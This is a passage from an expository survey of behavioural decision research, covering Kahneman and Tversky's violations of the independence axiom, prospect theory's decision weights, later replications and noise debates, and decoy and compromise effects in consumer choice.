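Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 taken away from both options. With u(0) set to 0, the popular answer to Problem 1 means that

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), so 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500).

The popular answer to Problem 2 implies that 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400). Theorists call this pattern the *common-consequence effect*, after the part shared by both options, which should cancel out.

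Kahneman and Tversky report that 61 per cent of respondents gave both popular answers. This does not quite fit their other percentages, which imply that at least 65 per cent gave both if the same 72 people answered both questions. Perhaps some people answered only one. The gap is small, and a more serious doubt is whether 61 per cent is typical. According to Mongin, most of the other main tests of the 1970s found that between 27 and 42 per cent of people violated the axiom, and he attributes the higher figure to Kahneman and Tversky's skill in choosing the numbers. Their result shows that people can be led to violate the axiom in large numbers, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do so when the lotteries have not been chosen for that purpose.

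The violations are harder to put down to carelessness, because people who violate the axiom nearly all do so in the same direction. A person can violate it by taking the safe option in Problem 1 and the larger prize in Problem 2, or by doing the opposite. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, at most 17 per cent can have done the opposite, since only that many chose the 34 per cent chance of 2,400 in Problem 2.

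Another set of problems is simpler because each option has only one prize. Ninety-five people answered Problems 3 and 4, and 66 answered Problems 7 and 8.

| Question | Larger prize | Smaller prize | Share taking the smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| Problem 4 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| Problem 7 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 86% |
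| Problem 8 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 27% |

In Problem 4, both probabilities are a quarter of what they were in Problem 3. We can therefore get Problem 4 by mixing each option in Problem 3 with a 75 per cent chance of nothing, which is the kind of change that the axiom says must not reverse a preference. Most people reversed it. Again with u(0) = 0, preferring the certain 3,000 means that

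u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000),

while preferring the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 means that

0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000).

Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.80 u(4,000) > u(3,000), so the two preferences contradict each other. If all 95 people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of them must have contradicted themselves this way, and Kahneman and Tversky say over half did.

This is the *common-ratio effect*. It does not require a certain option. Problem 3 guarantees 3,000, but Problem 7 guarantees nothing. Problem 8 divides both probabilities in Problem 7 by 450, so the smaller prize is still twice as likely as the larger one. Choosing a 90 per cent chance of 3,000 in Problem 7 implies that u(3,000) is more than half of u(6,000), but choosing a 0.1 per cent chance of 6,000 in Problem 8 implies that it is less than half. People seem to treat a 90 per cent chance as much better than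 a 45 per cent chance, but to see little difference between 0.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

The pattern also appears when the prizes are holidays. Most people preferred a certain one-week holiday in England to a 50 per cent chance of a three-week holiday in England, France and Italy. But most preferred a 5 per cent chance of the three-week holiday to a 10 per cent chance of the one-week holiday.

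Preferences reverse for losses. When the amounts in Problem 3 were changed to losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. When the amounts in Problem 4 were changed to losses, 58 per cent preferred a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000. This pattern also violates the axiom, and it rules out the explanation that people simply like certainty, because certainty increases the aversion to a loss as well as the appeal of a gain.

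### The two-stage problem

Kahneman and Tversky also gave 141 people a game in two stages. The first stage has a 75 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing. Before the game starts, players must choose whether they will receive 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 if they reach the second stage. The overall chance of winning is therefore 25 per cent for the 3,000 and 0.25 × 0.80, or 20 per cent, for the 4,000. These are the options in Problem 4, yet 78 per cent chose the 3,000, almost the same as the 80 per cent who chose it in Problem 3 and more than double the 35 per cent who chose it in Problem 4.

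Kahneman and Tversky call this the *isolation effect*. People ignore the stage that both options share and choose as if they had already reached the next one, where the 3,000 is certain. *Choices, Values, and Frames*, their 1983 lecture, reports the same result with small sums of real money. In the two-stage version, 74 per cent of 85 people took a sure $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $45. When 81 other people saw the same odds in one stage, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, only 42 per cent chose the $30. If the two groups were alike, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

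The two-stage problem complicates the claim that people violate the independence axiom. People who ignore a shared first stage are choosing consistently with the axiom, because adding a 75 per cent chance of nothing to both options doesn't change their preference. The result instead contradicts a usually unstated assumption that a lottery in stages is the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries. In the mathematics of expected utility, the two lotteries are a single object, so the axiom cannot hold for one and fail for the other. People who see them as different gambles can obey the axiom when the shared part is a separate, visible stage and violate it when they see only the multiplied probabilities.

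So an experiment like Problems 3 and 4 cannot show which assumption is at fault. Someone who chose inconsistently there may reject the axiom, or may accept it but fail to see a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 as a one-in-four chance of getting an 80 per cent chance of it. Most decision theorists have blamed the axiom. Mongin thinks the most influential reason may be the practical one that alternatives to expected utility are easier to build if the principle of compound lotteries stays in place. The economist Uzi Segal is an exception, and in 1990 he worked out a theory that gives up the principle instead. The isolation effect seems to me to support his side, at least in part. If people dislike following the axiom, as the usual reading holds, it is odd that they follow it unprompted whenever the common part is easy to see.

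People who consider the parts of a problem separately can choose a worse combination than one available to them. In another problem from the 1983 lecture, 150 people made two decisions together. In the first, 84 per cent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73 per cent who made both choices ended up with a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would have given them the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, which is $10 better whether they won or lost. All 86 people who saw the two combined lotteries side by side chose the better one.

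### How decision weights explain the pattern

The 1979 article also contains a theory, which Kahneman and Tversky called *prospect theory*. It changes expected utility in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, not as levels of total wealth. They also weigh each outcome by a *decision weight*, which depends on its probability but does not equal it. Let v be the value of an outcome and π the weight. A lottery that offers *x* with probability *p*, *y* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing is then worth

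π(*p*) v(*x*) + π(*q*) v(*y*),

with a small change if every outcome is a gain or every outcome is a loss.

Decision weights differ from beliefs, since a person can know that a chance is 80 per cent and still let it count for much less than 80 per cent of a certainty. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a ticket for a $300 prize. Raising the chance of winning from 95 to 100 per cent, or from 0 to 5 per cent, seems to matter more than raising it from 30 to 35 per cent. The weights therefore change quickly near impossibility and certainty, and slowly in between. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

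In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky described only the general shape of the weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later supplied a formula,

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, with the value of a gain *x* equal to *x*^0.88. These were median estimates from 25 graduate students, who had nothing to do with the 1979 respondents, so it is a fair test to put the old problems through the formula. For Problems 3 and 4, set the value of 4,000 at 100, which makes 3,000 worth 77.6.

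| Option | Decision weight | Value of the prize | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 | 100 | 60.7 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 | 77.6 | 22.6 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 | 100 | 26.1 |

The theory predicts the more popular choice in both problems. Choosing the larger prize raises the value by 29 per cent. In Problem 3 this means giving up certainty, which cuts the weight by 39 per cent, so people choose the smaller prize. In Problem 4 the weight falls by only 10 per cent, so they choose the larger one. Under expected utility, a person should make the same choice in both problems, because the probability falls by a fifth in each.

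Problems 1 and 2 work in a similar way. Set the value of 2,500 at 100, which makes 2,400 worth 96.5. In the 1992 version the weights depend on the chance of winning a given prize or a better one, as they did for the car buyer with rank-dependent utility. In Problem 1, the 2,500 therefore gets the weight *w*(0.33) = 0.334, and the 2,400 gets *w*(0.99) − *w*(0.33) = 0.577. The gamble is worth

0.334 × 100 + 0.577 × 96.5 = 89.1,

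against 96.5 for the certain 2,400. The missing 1 per cent costs nearly 9 per cent of the weight. In Problem 2, where neither option is close to certain, the chance of 2,500 is worth 33.4 and the chance of 2,400 only 32.7.

The 1979 version of prospect theory also accounts for these choices, provided that the weights on probabilities of 0.34 and 0.66 add up to less than 1. If people chose the certain 2,400, then v(2,400) is greater than π(0.66) v(2,400) + π(0.33) v(2,500). If they also chose the 33 per cent chance of 2,500, then π(0.33) v(2,500) is greater than π(0.34) v(2,400). Together, these inequalities imply that π(0.66) + π(0.34) < 1. Kahneman and Tversky took this as evidence that people give complementary chances less total weight than they give a certainty.

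The 1992 estimates do not fit every result. In Problem 7 they make a 45 per cent chance of 6,000 slightly better than a 90 per cent chance of 3,000, by 39.5 to 38.7 on a scale where 6,000 is worth 100, but 86 per cent of people chose the 3,000. They correctly predict the majority choice in Problem 8. Some people's weights and values must differ from the median student's, and one curve with one exponent was unlikely to fit every group. The mismatch is stronger evidence against the particular numbers than against the qualitative account.

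As with the car buyer, decision weights alone cannot make a choice depend on the menu. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman propose that people simplify the problem before applying these weights. They may cancel parts that the options share, and they drop any option that they can see is worse than another. This stage depends on the menu, but dropping an inferior option leaves the others unchanged. Prospect theory therefore gives no reason to expect that adding an inferior option would make an existing one more popular.

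### Which work is "Kahneman 1982"?

A citation of "Kahneman 1982" for violations of independence could mean either of two works. For choices, the more likely one is Kahneman and Tversky's *The Psychology of Preferences*, a popular account of their work on risky decisions published in *Scientific American* in January 1982. *Psychology of Preferences*, an extract from the article, includes the observation that most people are very sensitive to the difference between certainty and high probability, but fairly insensitive to differences in the middle of the range. This is the idea behind the violations of the independence axiom, so the article is a reasonable, if second-hand, citation for them.

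The extract's main example concerns wording. Physicians chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the certain 200. Other respondents read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the safe one meant 400 people dying. Kahneman and Tversky reported in their 1983 lecture that 72 per cent of 152 people chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, but only 22 per cent of 155 did when they read about deaths. The majority choice reversed although both groups had the same two options.

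The other candidate is *Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases*, a volume that Kahneman edited with Paul Slovic and Tversky. It takes its title from a 1974 article about three rules of thumb, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describe as ways of estimating probabilities, frequencies and values. Most of the book is about beliefs. One question describes Steve, a shy and tidy man, and asks how likely he is to be a farmer, a salesman, a pilot, a librarian or a physician. Another describes Linda, who studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, recount that many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The Linda question asks for a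 judgment of probability, not a choice between options that a person might receive, so it tests neither the independence axiom nor menu independence.

Neither work tests the effect of an added option. The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto tested it in a 1982 experiment, in which Kahneman had no part. The 1979 article is the original source for Kahneman and Tversky's findings on the independence axiom, and it would be unfair to cite it under Kahneman's name alone. In a 2014 interview that Starmer and Sugden quote, Kahneman said that Tversky was the decision theorist of the pair and that "I had nothing to do with the axioms".

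## Later tests of the independence axiom

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 results hold up well in replications. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the same questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting only the amounts and currencies. The answers followed the original pattern for 94 per cent of the items, though some effects were smaller. They also replicated 12 of the 13 comparisons that Kahneman and Tversky made between questions.

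The 1979 results were not a fluke of one group of students, but we cannot learn how common violations are elsewhere by asking the same questions again.

### Pooled results

The economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected the data from several decades of experiments, covering the common-consequence effect in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and the common-ratio effect in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022). In every experiment, each participant answered both questions of a pair. Participants who violate the axiom in the standard direction take the safe option in the first question and the riskier one in the second, while others violate it in the reverse direction. Either effect is present when clearly more people violate the axiom in one direction than in the other.

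| | Common-consequence effect | Common-ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 81 | 143 |
| Pairs of answers | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Standard effect | 38 experiments (47%) | 85 experiments (59%) |
| No clear effect | 27 experiments (33%) | 43 experiments (30%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 experiments (20%) | 15 experiments (10%) |

People often satisfy the axiom. In a preprint of the common-consequence paper, Blavatskyy and colleagues report, for 83 experiments, the share of participants whose two answers were consistent with expected utility. That share ranges from 26 to 95 per cent and is at least half in 65 of the experiments.

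Consistent answers are weaker support for the axiom than they look, because someone who tossed a coin for each answer would be consistent half the time. People whose preferences violate the axiom also answer many pairs of questions consistently. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, calculated that somebody with typical prospect theory preferences would violate the axiom in only 383 of 3,645 versions of the common-ratio problem, or about 10 per cent. In the others, one option is so much better that scaling down the probabilities does not change the choice.

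In most experiments, most people answer a given pair of questions consistently with the axiom, but perhaps hardly anyone would satisfy it in every possible choice.

### Where the violations appear

Many experiments have reused the same few probabilities. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found that 48 of the 143 common-ratio experiments used the probabilities from Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 3 and 4, and 34 of the 81 common-consequence experiments used Allais's. In common-ratio experiments with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, the share of participants who violated the axiom in the standard direction was 30 percentage points larger than the share who violated it in the opposite direction. With other probabilities, the gap was 19 points. In common-consequence experiments, the gap was 17 points with Allais's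 probabilities and −3 with others, so the standard effect appears, on average, only with Allais's probabilities.

One experiment in the common-ratio data shows how much the numbers matter. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox (2019) offered 137 people a choice between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $40, and then between the same prizes with both probabilities multiplied by a common ratio. They described the options in both a plain format and a "transparent" one, which Blavatskyy and colleagues group with frequency descriptions.

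| Common ratio | Standard violations, plain format | Standard violations, transparent format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 30% |

In the plain format, between a fifth and nearly two thirds of participants violate the axiom, depending on the ratio. The transparent format removes most of the violations. Other experiments have found a similar effect of format. When Carlin (1992) used hypothetical prizes of $3,000 and $4,000, 40 per cent of people violated the axiom in the standard direction with ordinary lotteries, but only 22 per cent did with lotteries in stages. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage problem, where people ignored a shared first stage once they could see it.

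The common-consequence effect tends to reverse when the experimenter divides the probability taken from the middle prize about equally between the top prize and nothing. In Allais's first question, by contrast, the risky lottery moves an 11 per cent chance away from the middle prize, with 10 points going to the top prize and 1 to nothing. Baillon and colleagues (2016) tested four versions with a roughly equal split, using real money and collecting about 155 answers to each. Between 39 and 56 per cent of participants violated the axiom in the reverse direction, and at most 6 per cent in the standard one.

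### Stakes, payment and certainty

In the pooled common-consequence data, about three times as many people violated the axiom in the standard direction as in the reverse when choices were hypothetical. With real money, the reverse violations were slightly more common. These results seem to support economists' frequent distrust of answers to hypothetical questions, but the experiments with real money also had smaller prizes and often different probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real money.

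Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Beattie and Loomes (1997), Linde and Vis (2017) and *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) all tested the common-ratio effect with and without real payment for the same prizes. Huck and Müller (2012) did the same for the common-consequence effect with a representative sample of Dutch adults. The table gives the share of people who violated the axiom in the standard direction, with the number of participants in brackets.

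| Study | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Beattie and Loomes | 47% (49) | 37% (49) |
| DeKay and colleagues | 53% (189) | 48% (93) |
| Linde and Vis, students | 41% (74) | 36% (102) |
| Huck and Müller | 15% (501) | 19% (524) |

Payment seems to reduce common-ratio violations slightly, if at all, and it did not reduce Huck and Müller's.

The size of the prizes matters more. Huck and Müller's top prize in these two groups was worth about $28. When they offered another 401 people hypothetical prizes in the millions, the share of standard violations rose to 34 per cent. In a common-ratio experiment with 111 people, Nebout and Dubois (2014) used hypothetical prizes of 15 and 20 euros and found more reverse violations (32 per cent) than standard ones (22 per cent). With prizes four times as large, reverse violations fell to 4 per cent and standard ones rose to 51 per cent.

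We don't know whether large real prizes would have the same effect, since nobody can afford to run Allais's experiment with real millions. Within the modest range that experimenters do pay, larger real prizes went with more standard violations in the pooled common-consequence data and fewer in the pooled common-ratio data. The second result is not statistically reliable once Blavatskyy and colleagues allow for similarities between experiments in the same country.

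Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 7 and 8 suggest that violations don't require a guaranteed option, because neither problem has one. The pooled analyses can't test this, since they include only experiments in which one option is guaranteed. DeKay and colleagues distinguish a *certainty effect* from a *possibility effect*, which arises when the scaled-down probabilities are tiny, such as a 2 per cent chance of $50 against a 1 per cent chance of $120.

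Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) suspect that people choose the certain option mainly because they dislike the possibility of getting nothing. In the usual problems, only the certain option rules that out, so this dislike would lead to the same choices as a preference for certainty. Their laboratory experiments support this "zero effect", and they found little or no evidence that certainty matters in itself. The zero effect would explain why people still violate the axiom when the safer option is very likely, but not certain, to pay.

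### Could noise produce the pattern?

People often choose differently when they face the same question twice within a short time. In 2005 the economist Graham Loomes pointed out that this inconsistency could create a common-ratio effect among people whose underlying preferences obey the axiom. Suppose that *A* is the safe option, *B* is the gamble, and *C* and *D* are the same options with their probabilities multiplied by *r*. Under expected utility, the gap in value between *C* and *D* is *r* times the gap between *A* and *B*. If random errors in judgement are equally large in both questions, then

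P(*A* over *B*) = F(u(*A*) − u(*B*)),

P(*C* over *D*) = F(*r*[u(*A*) − u(*B*)]),

where F is a function that rises with the gap and equals ½ when the gap is zero. Someone who prefers *A* will therefore choose it more reliably than *C*, because a smaller gap is easier to misjudge.

Errors alone can make people who all maximise expected utility appear to violate independence. As an extreme case, suppose that 80 out of 100 such people prefer the safer option in both questions and the other 20 prefer the riskier one. In the first question, the gap between the options is wide and nobody makes a mistake, so 80 per cent choose the safer one. In the second, the 80 can hardly tell the options apart and choose at random, while the 20 still choose the riskier one, so only about 40 per cent choose the safer one. Kahneman and Tversky's figures for Problems 3 and 4 were 80 and 35 per cent. If the prizes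 led most people to prefer the riskier option, the same pattern of errors would produce the reverse effect.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, proposed to get around this by asking people for amounts of money instead of choices. For example, a participant states the sum *m* that would be exactly as good for certain as an 80 per cent chance of $30. The participant also states the sum *m*′ for which a 25 per cent chance would be exactly as good as a 20 per cent chance of $30. With u(0) = 0, expected utility implies

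u(*m*) = 0.80 u(30) and 0.25 u(*m*′) = 0.20 u(30),

so *m* and *m*′ should be equal. Someone who is specially attracted to certainty will accept a smaller *m* than *m*′. Errors make both answers vary, but if they average out to zero, the average difference between *m* and *m*′ is still zero for people who obey the axiom, even if one question produces larger errors than the other. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference of the common-ratio kind. They also gave the same participants ordinary choices, and showed how noise could produce the effect in people without the preference.

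Other economists dispute this result. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) separated noise from preferences without assuming a particular theory of choice or of how errors arise. In their new experiments, participants had systematic preferences that produced both effects and that noise could not explain.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object to the assumptions about noise. If a person's tastes vary from moment to moment but always obey expected utility, the person is as likely to choose *A* over *B* as *C* over *D*. Any systematic difference between the two probabilities would then count against the axiom after all.

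They also argue that noise can bias the valuations. Suppose the utility of money is its square root and a gamble has a utility of 4, so the correct answer is $16. A person whose judgement is off by 1 unit of utility, equally often in each direction, will say $9 or $25, which averages $17. If the error is 2 units, the answers are $4 and $36, which average $20. A noisier question thus gets a higher average answer even though the preference is the same. Aware of this problem, McGranaghan and colleagues also count how many people give the higher answer to each question, and in this example the two counts would be equal. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that this count can mislead too, if a person's errors in the two questions are related in certain ways. But errors like those in the example would create a common-ratio effect when the second question is noisier, so they would not explain why the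 900 participants showed none.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a different test, which rejects expected utility only if the majority switches sides between the two questions. The majority switched in the standard direction in 41 per cent of the 143 common-ratio experiments, and in the reverse direction in 7 per cent. For the choices in the 2024 experiment, both figures were 10 per cent. This test works well for one person's repeated choices, or for a group with similar preferences. A group with mixed preferences can fail it without violating the axiom, as the imaginary 100 people do.

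Asking participants for amounts has its own difficulties. They often answer by working down a list of prices, which Brown and Healy (2018) and Freeman and colleagues (2019) argue can distort the answers, for example by drawing people towards the middle of the list. McGranaghan and colleagues reply that the distortion may cancel out when both questions use the same list, because only the difference between the answers matters.

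In their 2026 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues used both methods on a much wider range of probabilities. They recruited 2,102 people online, and each gave 20 valuations and made 24 choices. Three of the choices might look like this:

- $27 for certain, or a 90 per cent chance of $35.
- $27 for certain, or a 90 per cent chance of $27 with a 9 per cent chance of $35.
- A 10 per cent chance of $27, or a 9 per cent chance of $35.

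The first and third choices test the common-ratio effect, and the second and third test the common-consequence effect. The first and second test whether people prefer a mixture of two options to both options, which the axiom rules out. The risky option in the second choice is a mixture of the two options in the first, with nine parts of the certain $27 to one part of the gamble.

McGranaghan and colleagues found both standard effects near the classic probabilities. Over much of the rest of the range, they found a modest common-ratio effect, a strong *reverse* common-consequence effect and a clear preference for mixtures. Valuations and choices showed the same pattern. This combination was also the most common among individuals, though it accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations comes from real differences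 between people and the rest from noise.

These results are evidence against the axiom, and they come from the researchers who had done most to question the common-ratio effect. They are also evidence against prospect theory and its main rivals, none of which can produce this combination of results. Noise may have exaggerated the common-ratio effect, but the evidence still contradicts expected utility.

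Errors may also come from the effort of working out what a lottery is worth. Experimenters can test this with a riskless "mirror" of a lottery, which pays the lottery's expected value for certain but takes as much arithmetic to value. Participants have overvalued mirrors of small chances of a gain and undervalued mirrors of large chances, the pattern prospect theory attributes to decision weights. Attitudes to risk cannot be the cause, because a mirror carries no risk. But this argument fails if participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries. The evidence is also indirect, because the axiom concerns preferences between two options, not the price of one.

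### Paying for one choice at random

Experimenters who pay real money usually ask many questions and pay for one of them, drawn at random. This keeps earlier winnings from affecting later choices. But the method assumes something very close to the axiom that the experiment tests.

Suppose there are *n* questions, and let *Z* be whatever the participant stands to receive from the other questions. Choosing *A* in one question then means choosing

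(1/*n*)*A* + (1 − 1/*n*)*Z*,

while choosing *B* means choosing the same mixture with *B* in place of *A*. Someone who satisfies the independence axiom will choose *A* whenever they would choose it in a single question that was certain to count. Someone who violates it might not, so their answer may not reveal the preference that the experimenter wants to know.

The problem is sizable. McGranaghan and colleagues paid one in five of their 2,102 participants for one of 46 decisions, so any given decision had a 1 in 230 chance of counting. A participant who thought about the whole session would see "$27 for certain" as a 1 in 230 chance of $27. Every question would then involve only tiny probabilities, so certainty should lose its appeal.

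Most people apparently treat each question as if it were the only one, just as they ignored the first stage of Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage problem. Beattie and Loomes paid 49 participants for one randomly selected problem, and 37 per cent still violated the axiom in the standard direction, compared with 47 per cent of those who answered hypothetically.

This makes the payment method workable, but like the two-stage problem it favours Segal's theory, which keeps the axiom but gives up the principle of compound lotteries. Theorists who keep that principle and give up the axiom have no good reason to expect people to treat each choice separately, and they would find randomly paid choices hard to interpret.

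An experimenter can avoid the difficulty by asking each person only one question and always paying them according to their answer. Different people then answer the two questions of a pair, so the experiment can't show whether any one person contradicts themselves, and the comparison depends on the groups being alike. Blavatskyy and colleagues needed both answers from each participant, so they left such experiments out of their common-ratio data.

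## How an added option changes choices: the attraction effect and its relatives

Experiments on the independence axiom usually offer two lotteries at a time. When a third option joins the menu, the ratio rule is the easiest condition to break, and the economist Gérard Debreu broke it with one example in his 1960 review of Luce's book. Someone is choosing a record to listen to. Between a Debussy quartet and a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony, they choose Debussy 60 per cent of the time. The figure is the same if the Beethoven is another recording, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. Between the two Beethovens they have no preference. The ratio rule gives the Debussy a weight of 3 and each Beethoven a weight of 2, so with all three records available the person should choose Debussy with probability

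3 / (3 + 2 + 2) = 43 per cent.

Someone who usually wants Debussy would now usually want Beethoven, only because the symphony comes in two versions. More plausibly, they choose a composer first and then a conductor, so Debussy keeps its 60 per cent.

Economists more often use an example about buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. Then the company adds a blue bus on the same route. The ratio rule predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time. But we would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which raises the odds of driving over taking the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

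This is the *similarity effect*, in which a new option draws more choices away from the options that resemble it than from the others. Tversky built a theory of choice around it in 1972. The effect does not violate regularity, because adding the blue bus does not raise anyone's chance of driving or of taking the red bus. It also does not show that anyone is inconsistent, since a group can break the ratio rule without any member changing their ranking, as in the runoff election.

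Regularity is a better test of whether the people in a group satisfy menu independence. People with fixed rankings do, so adding an option can't increase the number of them who choose an existing one, however much their tastes differ. If an option's share really rises when another is added, some people must be choosing differently because of the menu.

Regularity held up in early experiments. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found in 1963 that choices among gambles satisfied it even though they violated the ratio rule, and as late as 1977 Luce thought it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. The known exceptions were hypothetical. In an example by Corbin and Marley, a woman choosing between two hats in a small town is more likely to buy one if the shop has a duplicate of the other, since nobody else can then wear the same hat. Similarly, a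 diner who never orders the most expensive dish on a menu may order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Both people care about which other options are available, and a theorist can restore a fixed ranking by including this in the description of each option.

### The 1982 experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, looked for violations that did not depend on a rule of this kind. They asked 153 graduate and undergraduate business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for a camera and television sets. Each option had two attributes. For beer, these were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating out of 100 from a blind tasting:

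- The target cost $1.80 and had a rating of 50.
- The competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70.
- The decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40.

The target and the competitor each have an advantage, so a sensible person could choose either. The decoy costs as much as the target and has a lower rating, so nobody has a reason to buy it. Economists say that the target *dominates* the decoy, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The competitor does not dominate the decoy, because the decoy is cheaper. Either beer could serve as the target. For example, the $2.60 beer dominates a decoy priced at $3.00 with a rating of 70, but the cheap beer does not, because its rating is lower than the decoy's.

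Huber and his colleagues found that the target's share was on average 9.2 percentage points higher among students who saw a decoy than it was without one. The share rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of product, target and decoy position, against about 12 expected by chance. The average gain was 16 points for television sets, 13 for cars, about 10 for beers and restaurants, 4 for film and 2 for lotteries. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. Only 33 to 40 students saw each menu with a decoy, so the figure for any one product is rough.

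The position of the decoy also mattered. The table uses the beer example, in which the target is strong on price and weak on quality.

| Decoy's position | Example | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on the target's weak point | $1.80, rating 40 | 13 points |
| Much worse on the target's weak point | $1.80, rating 30 | 13 points |
| Worse on both | $2.20, rating 40 | 8 points |
| Worse on the target's strong point | $2.20, rating 50 | 4 points |

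The 4-point gain was not statistically reliable. Huber and colleagues thought that a decoy's closeness to the target might explain why some decoys worked better than others, since the least effective one was also the nearest to the competitor. That would be the reverse of the similarity effect, with the new option increasing the share of the option it resembles.

Students chose the decoy only about 2 per cent of the time. If nobody chooses the decoy, any change in the other two shares means that one of them has gone up, which violates regularity. Shares always change a little between groups, so such a violation is easy to find and uninteresting on its own. The evidence for the attraction effect is that the gains went so consistently to the target.

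Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The effect was much smaller in this comparison. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it, and in 78 per cent of the 552 pairs of answers the student chose the same option both times. In 69 pairs the student chose the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent, and in 40 pairs the reverse. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students were repeating their first choices, which would hide some of the effect. The 40 reversals show that people also change their choices for no apparent reason.

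In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported larger effects in an experiment with 372 students. Each pair of options appeared alone, with a decoy for one option, or with a decoy for the other.

| Option | Share with no decoy | Share with its own decoy | Share with the rival's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer, rating 65 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| $2.80 beer, rating 75 | 69% | 77% | 55% |
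| Car with the better ride | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| Car with the better mileage | 61% | 76% | 33% |

Regularity can be checked here without the first column. It implies that no option's share with a decoy can exceed its share in the pair, and the two shares in the pair add up to 100 per cent. So the two options' shares, each measured with its own decoy, can't add up to more than 100 per cent. They add up to 120 for the beers and 138 for the cars.

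All of these experiments described products as pairs of numbers, which is not how most shoppers see them. Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992) reported 22 experiments that used photographs and descriptions from a shopping catalogue, and sometimes the goods themselves. In one, sixty people chose between an Emerson microwave oven and a larger Panasonic, both at 35 per cent off, and 43 per cent took the Panasonic. Another sixty people could also choose a slightly larger Panasonic at only 10 per cent off, and the first Panasonic's share rose to 60 per cent.

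In another experiment, people could have $6 or exchange it for an elegant Cross pen, and one in ten received what they chose. Adding an unattractive pen, which 2 per cent of people chose, raised the Cross pen's share from 36 to 46 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a third experiment, people inspected paper towels and facial tissues before choosing. The good towels had a 63 per cent share when poor towels were also offered, and the good tissues had 42 per cent when poor tissues were offered instead. These shares add up to 105 per cent, which breaks regularity because the total should be at most 100, but chance could easily produce an excess that small with about 110 people in each group.

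### Options in the middle

An added option can also make a nearby option more popular when the nearby option does not dominate it. Students in a study by Simonson chose between a television set at $350 with a picture rating of 85 and one at $299 with a rating of 80. Some also saw an excellent set for $503, which put the $350 set in the middle. Others saw a poor one for $146, which put the $299 set in the middle. With the $503 set present, 51 per cent chose the $350 set and 23 per cent the $299 one. With the $146 set present, 43 per cent chose the $350 set and 48 per cent the $299 one. The odds of choosing the $350 set over the $299 one fell from better than two to one to slightly below even.

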